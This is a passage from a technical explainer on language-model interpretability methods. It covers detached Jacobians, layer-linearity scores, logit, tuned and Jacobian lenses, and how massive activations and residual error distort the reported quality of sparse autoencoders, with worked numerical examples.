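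Golden writes that the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance from the recorded embeddings. He considers this less of a problem for language models than for other networks, because a language model's inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs the map at points between them. However, replacing one token with another already changes the embedding by a large amount. Ablation and steering also move the stream to points that ordinary text may never produce, where a map computed on the original text may not hold.

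### Exact values and exact changes

The function $f(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$ illustrates the difference between the detached and the ordinary Jacobian. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, so $f(2)$ is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the linear map $0.881x$, which reproduces $f(2)$ exactly, apart from rounding.

The derivative of $f$ at 2 is 1.091. It is larger than 0.881 because increasing $x$ also increases the sigmoid. Multiplying 2 by the derivative gives 2.182, far from 1.762, but the derivative is much better than the frozen map for predicting what happens when $x$ changes slightly. Using the derivative, the estimate of $f(2.1)$ is 1.762 + 1.091 · 0.1 = 1.871, which is correct to three decimals, while the frozen map gives 1.850.

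| $x$ | True $f(x)$ | Frozen map, $0.881x$ | Derivative, $1.762 + 1.091(x-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.440 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |

The frozen map is value-exact, so it reproduces the output on the recorded input, while the derivative is change-exact and gives the correct rate of change there. Neither is reliable for large changes. The derivative is closer at $x = 1$, and the frozen map is closer at $x = 0.5$. Among the methods that concern normalization, direct logit attribution is value-exact and attribution patching is change-exact.

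Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains why multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input can fail to reproduce the output. If multiplying a function's input by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^k$, then its Jacobian times its input equals $k$ times its output. A ReLU network without biases has $k = 1$, so its Jacobian times its input equals its output. RMSNorm has $k = 0$, because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, so its Jacobian times its input is always zero. A product of two linear functions has $k = 2$, so its Jacobian times its input is twice its output. A transformer combines steps of all these kinds, so its Jacobian times its input has no simple relation to its output.

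Golden's method extends 2019 work by Mohan and colleagues on ReLU networks that remove noise from images. Those networks have no biases, and their ReLUs did not need to be frozen because a ReLU neuron's gate is also its derivative. If a neuron's input changes from 2 to 2.1, the frozen map and the derivative both correctly predict an output of 2.1. The two approaches agree as long as no neuron switches on or off. In a transformer, smooth gates, attention and normalization make them differ.

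### Several exact maps for the same input

The frozen map also depends on which factor one freezes. Suppose a gated neuron's gate weights produce $p$ and its other weights produce $q$, so that its activation is $\text{Swish}(p) \cdot q$. If $p = 2$ and $q = 3$, the activation is 1.762 · 3, or about 5.28. Freezing the gate gives the map $1.762q$, which attributes the whole activation to $q$. Freezing $q$ and the sigmoid inside Swish instead gives the map $2.642p$, which attributes the whole activation to $p$. The average of the two maps, $1.321p + 0.881q$, attributes half to each.

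All three maps reproduce the activation exactly, so accuracy is no reason to prefer Golden's choice to freeze the whole gate. None of the three shows that setting either $p$ or $q$ to zero would remove the entire activation.

Freezing the attention weights attributes a head's output to the tokens it attends to. In the earlier example with "Thanks for all the", a head at the last position puts most of its weight on "all". The frozen map leaves out the effect that "the" has through the query, although a different query might have shifted attention to another token.

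*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022), which splits BERT's embeddings into sums, mentions another way to rewrite a nonlinear function. Since $\text{ReLU}(s) = s + \text{ReLU}(-s)$, one can let the input pass through unchanged and treat the second term as an offset. For the neuron that receives 2 and −3, the paths then contribute 2 and −3, and the offset contributes 1. The total is still 0, as with the frozen gate, where both paths contributed 0.

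Both accounts are exact for this input, but they differ on whether the paths matter, and both wrongly predict the effect of removing the path that contributes −3. Removing it raises the activation from 0 to 2, while the frozen gate predicts no change and the fixed offset predicts a rise of 3.

Many different matrices can map one input vector exactly to one output vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, the two vectors provide only 3,072 equations for the matrix's 9.4 million entries, and adding any matrix that maps the input to zero leaves the fit unchanged. An exact reconstruction of one output is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it. Choosing between exact maps requires further evidence, such as how the model responds to changes in the input.

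### Matrices of low rank

Golden also analysed the structure of the matrices. Any matrix is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies the input's component along one direction by a strength, called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. Golden summarized how many terms matter using the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if only one term is nonzero, and 5 if five terms have equal strength and the rest are zero.

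Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Many of the strongest directions resembled the embeddings of relevant words. Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" after the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". The input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some that had no clear connection to the text. The output directions matched "most" and "first". Qwen 3 14B predicted "only" for the same text, and its directions became intelligible around layer 25.

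The evidence supports a weaker claim than Golden's conclusion that these models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. A rank-one matrix can reproduce any one output from any one nonzero input, so an exact low-rank map always exists. The rank of the detached Jacobian therefore depends on the choice of what to freeze as well as on the model. Stable rank also gives little weight to small singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and six of 1 has a stable rank of 1.06, although it uses seven directions. Different texts may also use different directions, so the model as a whole could use many dimensions even if each matrix used few.

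Golden also tested the matrices by using them for steering. He computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated text, and mixed the result into that text's activations at the same layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden regards this as validation that the matrices capture meaning.

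The test consists of one pilot example for each of three models, with no comparison to ordinary steering vectors. Such a comparison would be useful because a rank-one matrix maps every input to a multiple of the same vector. If the steering matrix is close to rank one, multiplying by it has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector.

### Fitting one map from layer to layer

A matrix that has to work on many inputs faces a harder test, because it cannot absorb the details of each one. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted such matrices between neighbouring layers of decoders including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. They recorded the stream vectors of many tokens before and after a layer and subtracted the mean from each set. With the vectors as the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, their linearity score amounts to

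$$1 - \min_A \frac{\lVert XA - Y \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The fraction is the mean squared error of the best linear map divided by the total variance of the vectors it should predict. This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to an FVU of 0.01.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found scores close to 1 for all the decoders they tested, and summarize the relationship between successive layers with a score of 0.99. The score dropped considerably when they subtracted each layer's input from its output, which leaves only what the layer added. They attribute the high scores partly to the small size of these additions.

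An example shows how strong this effect is. If every stream vector has length 1 and the layer adds a vector of length 0.1 at a right angle to it, the squared length of the result is 1.01. The identity map, which predicts that the layer does nothing, has a squared error of 0.01. Ignoring the means, its FVU is 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, so its score is just over 0.99. The best linear map does at least as well, so the score would be at least this high even if the layer added only random noise.

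The two versions of the score are in fact closely related. Let $U = Y - X$ be the layer's own contributions. If a matrix $B$ is used to predict $U$, the matrix $I + B$ predicts $Y$ with exactly the same error:

$$Y - X(I + B) = U - XB .$$

The smallest possible error is therefore the same for $Y$ and for $U$, and only the variance in the denominator differs:

$$\text{FVU}_Y = \text{FVU}_U \cdot \frac{\lVert U \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

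If a layer's contributions $U$ have 2 percent of the variance of the stream and a linear map explains only half of that variance, the FVU for the stream is 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.01. The layer gets a score of 0.99 even though it is far from linear, so its linearity has to be measured on $U$.

An experiment by Razzhigaev and colleagues shows that similarity between layers can be a misleading sign of linearity. They trained small models of 150 and 650 million parameters with an extra loss term that pushed the stream vectors of neighbouring layers towards the same direction. The layers' own contributions became less linear, perhaps because the model compensated for the restriction. Fine-tuning instead raised the linearity score of the layers' contributions in every test across seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

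They also removed the layers with the highest scores from some models, or replaced them with linear maps. Removing a few had little effect on performance. This is useful for making models smaller, but a layer can also be dispensable because it adds little, whether or not the function it computes is linear.

A linear map may fit the whole model poorly even if linear maps fit each layer well. If each of 32 layers independently lost 1 percent of the variance, about 72 percent would remain at the end, since $0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$. This estimate is rough because later layers can amplify or reduce earlier errors. An average score can also hide large errors on a few tokens, which Razzhigaev and colleagues found in some layers of OPT-1.3B.

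### Fitting the MLP layers of BERT

Mickus and colleagues avoided the problem of the residual connection by fitting a linear map from the input of each MLP layer in BERT-base to its output. They wanted to know whether the layers had learned to stay in a range where their nonlinear activation function is almost linear. This was possible in principle, since the usual activation functions are nearly linear for large positive inputs.

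They ran the model on 10,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, almost 900,000 tokens, and fitted a least-squares regression for each layer. This left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They fitted and evaluated the maps on the same data, which if anything makes the fit look slightly better than it is, but this should hardly matter with so many tokens and only 768 input dimensions.

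The nonlinear part is also sizable. Mickus and colleagues measured how much each group of components contributes to an embedding, using the projection ratio of the group's vector to the whole embedding. These shares add up to 1. The MLP layers' share was 0.4 or more at most depths, while attention's share never averaged above 0.3.

BERT is an early post-norm model, so these figures may not apply to current decoders. The figures are still compatible with the scores of 0.99, because an MLP layer with an FVU of 0.5 can have little effect on the score between layers if the vectors it adds to the stream are short.

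### Lenses as linear maps to the output

The logit lens and its successors use a linear map to skip all the layers between a middle layer and the output. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in 2020, and Belrose and colleagues followed with the tuned lens in 2023. Both compute next-token probabilities of the form

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}(M_l\, x^l + c_l)\big),$$

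where $x^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $M_l$ is a matrix and $c_l$ is a constant vector. They differ in how they choose $M_l$ and $c_l$.

The logit lens sets $M_l$ to the identity and $c_l$ to zero, so it leaves out exactly the vectors that the later components add. The tuned lens learns $M_l$ and $c_l$ for each layer to make the resulting probabilities match the full model's as closely as possible.

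A more recent lens averages derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, define the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, by

$$M_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad c_l = 0 .$$

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in each text, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onward. The matrix therefore describes how a small change in the stream at layer $l$ affects the final stream on average. For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.

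On each text, the derivative gives the exact first-order effect of a small change in the stream vector, but the lens multiplies the average derivative by the whole stream vector. The product need not equal the final vector, just as multiplying 2 by the derivative 1.091 did not give $f(2)$.

In the one-dimensional stream where a later layer adds $-\text{ReLU}(h)$, the three maps differ. The logit lens uses $h$ itself, and a least-squares line, standing in for the tuned lens, gives $0.75h - 0.58$. The third map uses the average derivative of the final value, which is 0.67 because the derivative is 0 when $h$ is 1 and 1 in the other two cases.

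| $h$ | Final value | Identity, $h$ | Fitted line, $0.75h - 0.58$ | Average derivative, $0.67h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.67 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −2.83 | −2.00 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.56 |

The fitted line comes closest to the final values because least squares minimizes this error. The average derivative has the largest error, but it is the only one of the three that gives the correct average effect of a small change.

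Gurnee and colleagues found the same order in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how far each lens's next-token probabilities were from the model's own using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the J-lens was less accurate than the logit lens through most of the model. They do not consider this a defect, because they designed the J-lens to find concepts that the model uses while computing its output, not to predict that output.

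### What the lenses find

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, which is neither in the prompt nor the next token. One prompt requires the model to think of Mars to answer "red". In the J-lens, the top token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through the layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it produced meaningless word fragments in the first 58 percent of the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

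The J-lens ranked the intermediate concepts highest in all six sets, though its advantage over the logit lens was modest in two of them. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost none of the concepts in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

The test's design disadvantages the tuned lens because it includes only concepts that differ from the output the tuned lens learns to predict. Interventions give stronger evidence. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses. Swapping two concepts along their J-lens directions was also more likely to change the answer to the one the new concept implied.

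Gurnee and colleagues also found why the tuned lens predicts well in early layers. Its matrix is almost the identity in the first third of the model, and removing its constant $c_l$ made its output nearly the same as that of the logit lens. The improvement over the logit lens therefore came from the constant, which does not depend on the text. A lens can reduce its prediction error this way without extracting anything more from the activation. All three lenses agree in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

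### A small share of the variance with a large effect

The J-lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues also reconstructed activations as sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The reconstructions typically explain only a small share of the activations' variance, and never more than 10 percent.

This small share still had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They represented each item as a vector, the average activation it produces minus the average for other concepts. A sum of 16 J-lens directions accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of each vector's variance. They then swapped the model's item for another, using either this part of the vectors or the remainder, and scaled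 both changes to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-lens part and 5 percent with the remainder.

The comparison somewhat favours the J-lens, because the task is to name a word and the J-lens directions come from derivatives of the model's output. The remainder matters for other behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-lens part, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning.

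## Sparse dictionaries and what their error scores hide

The J-lens describes an activation with one direction per vocabulary token, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from activations. Researchers use SAEs because it is often hard to tell what an activation represents from the exact sum over its components.

A component such as an MLP layer adds a single vector per token, and that vector usually mixes several kinds of information. Splitting the layer into neurons helps only partly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition. A model may represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few concepts are present at once. An activation would then be the sum of a few concept directions, which an SAE is trained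 to find.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) presents a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It calls the directions an SAE learns "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that researchers think the model represents. A latent may not match a feature.

### Encoder, decoder and error

An SAE has $M$ latents, many more than the $d$ dimensions of the stream. The encoder assigns each latent a non-negative number, its activation, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions with these numbers as weights:

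$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j\, d_j .$$

The direction $d_j$ is column $j$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active. The SAE's $L_0$ is the average number of active latents per token.

The common choices of $\sigma$ are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. We can compare them using three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and an encoder that uses the same directions. For the activation (3, 4), the dot products are 3, 4 and 5.

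| Rule | Latent activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) |
| ReLU, biases of −4.8 | 0, 0, 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) |
| TopK with $k = 1$ | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 4.8 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |

With ReLU, the bias that switches off the first two latents also shrinks the third. TopK and JumpReLU largely separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how active they are.

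All three types train on the squared reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. A ReLU SAE adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j$, to keep most activations at zero. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. If $x$ is 5 times a latent's direction, the activation $f$ that minimizes $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $5 - \lambda/2$, or 4.5 for $\lambda = 1$. TopK needs no penalty because $k$ fixes the number of active latents, and JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

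The reconstruction is linear in the latent activations, but those activations are not linear in $x$. Suppose an attention layer adds (3, 0) to the stream and an MLP layer adds (0, 4). With $k = 1$, encoding the attention vector alone activates the first latent at 3, and encoding the MLP vector alone activates the second at 4. Encoding their sum activates only the third latent, at 5. If we hold fixed which latents are active, we can still divide this 5 between the two layers using the third latent's dot product with each vector, which is 1.8 for attention and 3.2 for the MLP.

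The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, so

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j + e .$$

A readout is therefore exactly the sum of contributions from the active latents, the bias and the error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this identity to study Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE after each of the model's 26 layers and each SAE's error kept in the computation as an extra term. The SAEs have 425,984 latents in total, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons.

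The identity holds for any dictionary, however poor, because $e$ contains whatever the latents don't reconstruct. The usual measure of a dictionary's quality is therefore the size of $e$.

### The fraction of variance unexplained

Researchers score SAEs with the same FVU as linear maps between layers:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

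where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Papers that report "explained variance" give one minus this number.

FVU gives the most weight to directions with large variance. In many language models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance.

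The cause is massive activations, like those that lengthen the first token's vector in GPT-2 medium. Early MLP layers write these extremely large values into a few stream dimensions at a few tokens, and the model uses them for attention sinks. A few tokens can dominate the variance. If 1 percent of tokens have vectors of length 100 in one fixed direction, and the rest have vectors of length 3 in varied directions, the fixed direction accounts for over 90 percent of the variance.

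To see what this does to the score, split the error into its part along PC1 and the remainder. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the same is true of $x - \bar{x}$. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

$\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the same ratio computed along PC1 alone, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the ratio for all other directions, whose variance Delisle and Tan call content variance. Suppose PC1 has 99 percent of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses a third of the other 1 percent. The FVU is then 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 0.33 = 0.0033. The SAE would correctly be reported as explaining 99.67 percent of the variance, even though it missed a third of the content variance.

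Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and four times as many latents as stream dimensions, and the errors closely matched this case. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of the total, so content FVU was almost exactly $1/(1-w)$ times the reported FVU.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
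| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3 |

The Qwen SAE has by far the best total FVU of the five but the worst content FVU, while the Gemma SAE is last on total FVU and second best on content FVU. Differences in total FVU between models can therefore reflect the shape of their activations more than the quality of the SAEs.

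The SAEs do learn something about the remaining directions. With 64 coefficients outside PC1, principal component analysis left 54 percent of GPT-2's content variance unexplained, or 36 percent when the best 64 components were selected for each token. The SAE left 14 percent.

### Important latents that do not recur

Massive activations also distort a second common measurement, the increase in a model's loss when researchers set one latent to zero in the reconstruction. Researchers use this increase to choose which latents to study. If the most important latents reflected real structure in the model, an SAE trained from a different random initialization should find them again.

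Delisle and Tan counted latents from the two SAEs as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia.

For example, suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One SAE could learn the latents (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) and activate each at 10. The second coordinates cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Another SAE could do the same with (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each latent in the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each latent in the second, so none of them counts as shared. There are infinitely many such pairs, and TopK's loss is the same for all of them.

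Setting one latent of the first pair to zero leaves (6, −8, 0). PC1 is now too small, and the second coordinate is −8 when it should be 0. Delisle and Tan tested whether the loss rises because the parts perpendicular to PC1 no longer cancel. For each of the top 50 latents, they removed only the perpendicular part, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2 this reproduced 97.5 percent of the effect of removing the whole latent. A latent can thus look important because the reconstruction depends on it, even if its direction doesn't represent anything in the model.

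They call such latents "tiles". Each SAE had 38 to 106 of them, about 1 percent of its active dictionary, and almost none recurred in other runs. Tiles also use up capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had directions partly aligned with PC1.

The example also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise activation size. The pair of latents needs activations that add up to 20, while a single latent along PC1 would need 12. TopK doesn't penalise the larger total, but an L1 penalty does, so it favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation size to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, and content FVU changed by less than 1 percent. ReLU SAEs, which have such a penalty by design, reached 95 to 100 percent in every model. But in a separate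 set of ten GPT-2 runs, a penalty of the same strength left a median of 53 latents in use, and the SAEs reconstructed none of the content variance.

### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan recommend a different correction, which they call bypass. They subtract each activation's projection onto PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the projection back to the reconstruction. This preserves the signal the language model needs for its attention sinks. The last column of the table shows how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

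| Model | Content FVU, standard → bypass | Top 50 shared | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73.0% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7% → 22.3% | 6.0% → 92.0% | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% → 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% → 21.8% | 6.0% → 99.5% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% → 21.5% | 92.0% → 94.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

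Reproducibility improved a lot wherever the problem existed, but reconstruction improved much only in Qwen. The bypass also gives the SAE one extra coefficient, the size of the PC1 projection. Reducing $k$ to 63 to compensate kept 99 percent of the improvement in Qwen and 68 to 80 percent in three other models.

Anyone with an existing SAE can get most of the reproducibility without retraining, by ranking the importance of only those latents whose squared cosine with PC1 is below 0.01. This excluded at most 4 percent of the latents, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred. Content FVU doesn't change, because the reconstruction stays the same.

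Better rankings also helped somewhat with steering. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of five latents from a sentence with a different subject. With latents from the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded the PC1-aligned latents, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases, respectively. In Pythia-160M, it failed with every ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64 percent of the time whether or not they excluded those latents.

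Bypass did not, however, make the dictionary as a whole more stable. Between 44 and 68 percent of all latents recurred with it. Automatically generated explanations of the top latents became more accurate in five models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Bypass changed the performance of classifiers built on 20 latents by less than one percentage point on average. The instability also depends on how one measures importance. In GPT-2, when importance was measured by replacing a latent's nonzero activations with other typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83 percent of the top 50 latents recurred even without bypass.

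The problem also varies with the layer and the preprocessing. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top 50 recurred without any correction. Dropping the first token of each text reduces PC1's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the same step leaves it at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Among published dictionaries, content FVU is 2 to 5 percent higher than total FVU in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and about twice as high in Gemma Scope 2. In Qwen Scope it is about 99 times as high. That ratio falls to 1.03 after excluding the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, which the developers also excluded in training.

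OpenAI's SAEs do well partly because they first rescale every activation to the same length. For one of these SAEs, the content FVU is 1.03 times the total FVU on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times on the original ones. A reported FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers and whether their activations were rescaled.

A change that improves a dictionary can even make its total score worse. Delisle and Tan also trained Qwen SAEs on whitened activations, which have roughly equal variance in all directions. Content error fell by 39 percent, slightly more than with bypass, while total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Before training the SAE, it removes the part of a layer's activations that is passed on from earlier layers. This lowered explained variance but produced fewer duplicate latents, and in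 Gemma 2 9B the score of single-latent classifiers rose from 0.786 to 0.840.

PC1 still matters to the model. When Delisle and Tan removed the contributions that 141 PC1-aligned latents made along PC1 in Qwen, the loss rose by 6.1. An SAE that reconstructed the content well but lost PC1 would be useless inside the model, so the two FVUs should be reported together.

### An error that larger dictionaries do not remove

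These SAEs leave a considerable error even with PC1 set aside. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found signs that larger dictionaries will not eliminate it. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes, the largest with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations. Because they rescaled every activation to the same length, massive activations cannot have dominated their scores.

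They fitted the normalized error, which is an FVU on rescaled activations, as a function of the computing power $C$ used to train the SAE:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is a fraction of the computing power that went into GPT-4's own training. The second term shrinks slowly. Halving it takes almost 4,000 times as much computation. The first term, 0.09, does not shrink at all. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor, but including one fitted the data substantially better.

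A second fit describes SAEs trained until they stop improving, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active. Its floor is $\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \log k)$, which gives about 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.16 for $k = 512$. Allowing 16 times as many active latents lowers the floor by only a fifth.

The floor is an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes tested, and it cannot hold for every size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would be useless for interpretation because its latents would have no structure.

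Smaller dictionaries can also reach low error through uninteresting solutions. The preprint of the same paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), reports that GPT-2 SAEs with $k = 512$, close to the stream's 768 dimensions, learned many latents that were active on a large share of tokens, much like principal components. These latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret, and the SAEs' error no longer followed the scaling laws.

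Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may exist because activations contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, random noise, which no dictionary could compress.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error to find out what it contains. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, where reconstruction is easier. Massive activations should have little effect on their figures, since total and content FVU are nearly equal for these dictionaries.

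They first predicted the squared length of the error with a linear readout of the original activation. On held-out activations, this explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in most SAEs, though less in the first and last few layers. It worked much better than predicting from the activation's length or, except in the first layers, from the token's identity.

One would expect this if the error were a sum of sparse features with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose one feature is either absent or adds (3, 0) to the error, and another is either absent or adds (0, 2). The squared length of the error is then 0, 9, 4 or 13, and the linear readout $3x_1 + 2x_2$ gives exactly these values.

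Next, they fitted a matrix $B$ and a constant to predict the error vector $e$ itself from $x$. The predicted part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and the remainder, $e - Bx$, is the nonlinear error. The linear error explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE.

An SAE makes a linear error when it misses a direction. If a dictionary has a latent for the first coordinate only, its error on $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(0, x_2)$, which is a fixed matrix times the activation. If the dictionary also has a JumpReLU latent for the second coordinate, with a threshold of 2, the error becomes nonlinear. When $x_2$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, the error in that coordinate is 1, 2, 0 or 0, and no straight line fits these values.

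The Gemma SAEs made their reconstructions about 10 percent too short, but this shrinkage can explain at most part of the linear error. Shrinkage produces linear error because it makes the error a multiple of the activation. If it were the only cause, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation, but the similarity was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active latents. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant fraction of the activations' variance, while the linear error fell as the dictionary grew. They divide the unexplained variance of a given SAE into three parts:

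- absent features, the part of the error that a larger dictionary would remove,
- linear error that would remain even in a very large dictionary, and
- nonlinear error, which hardly depends on dictionary size.

The estimate for very large dictionaries assumes that the fitted curves still hold at that size. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, so it may be constant only in middle layers. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

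Both kinds of error affect the model's predictions. In Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each kind restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, the linear error perhaps a little more. A method that discards the nonlinear error therefore loses something the later layers respond to.

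### What the remaining error might be

The best explanation for much of the linear error is that the dictionary has not yet learned some features. This error shrinks as latents are added, and an SAE trained on it learns latents that are easier to interpret than those of an SAE trained on the nonlinear error, though only by about 5 percentage points in an automated test. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 percent of it unexplained, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent. Missing features do not easily explain the nonlinear error, because if they caused it, it should also shrink as the dictionary grows.

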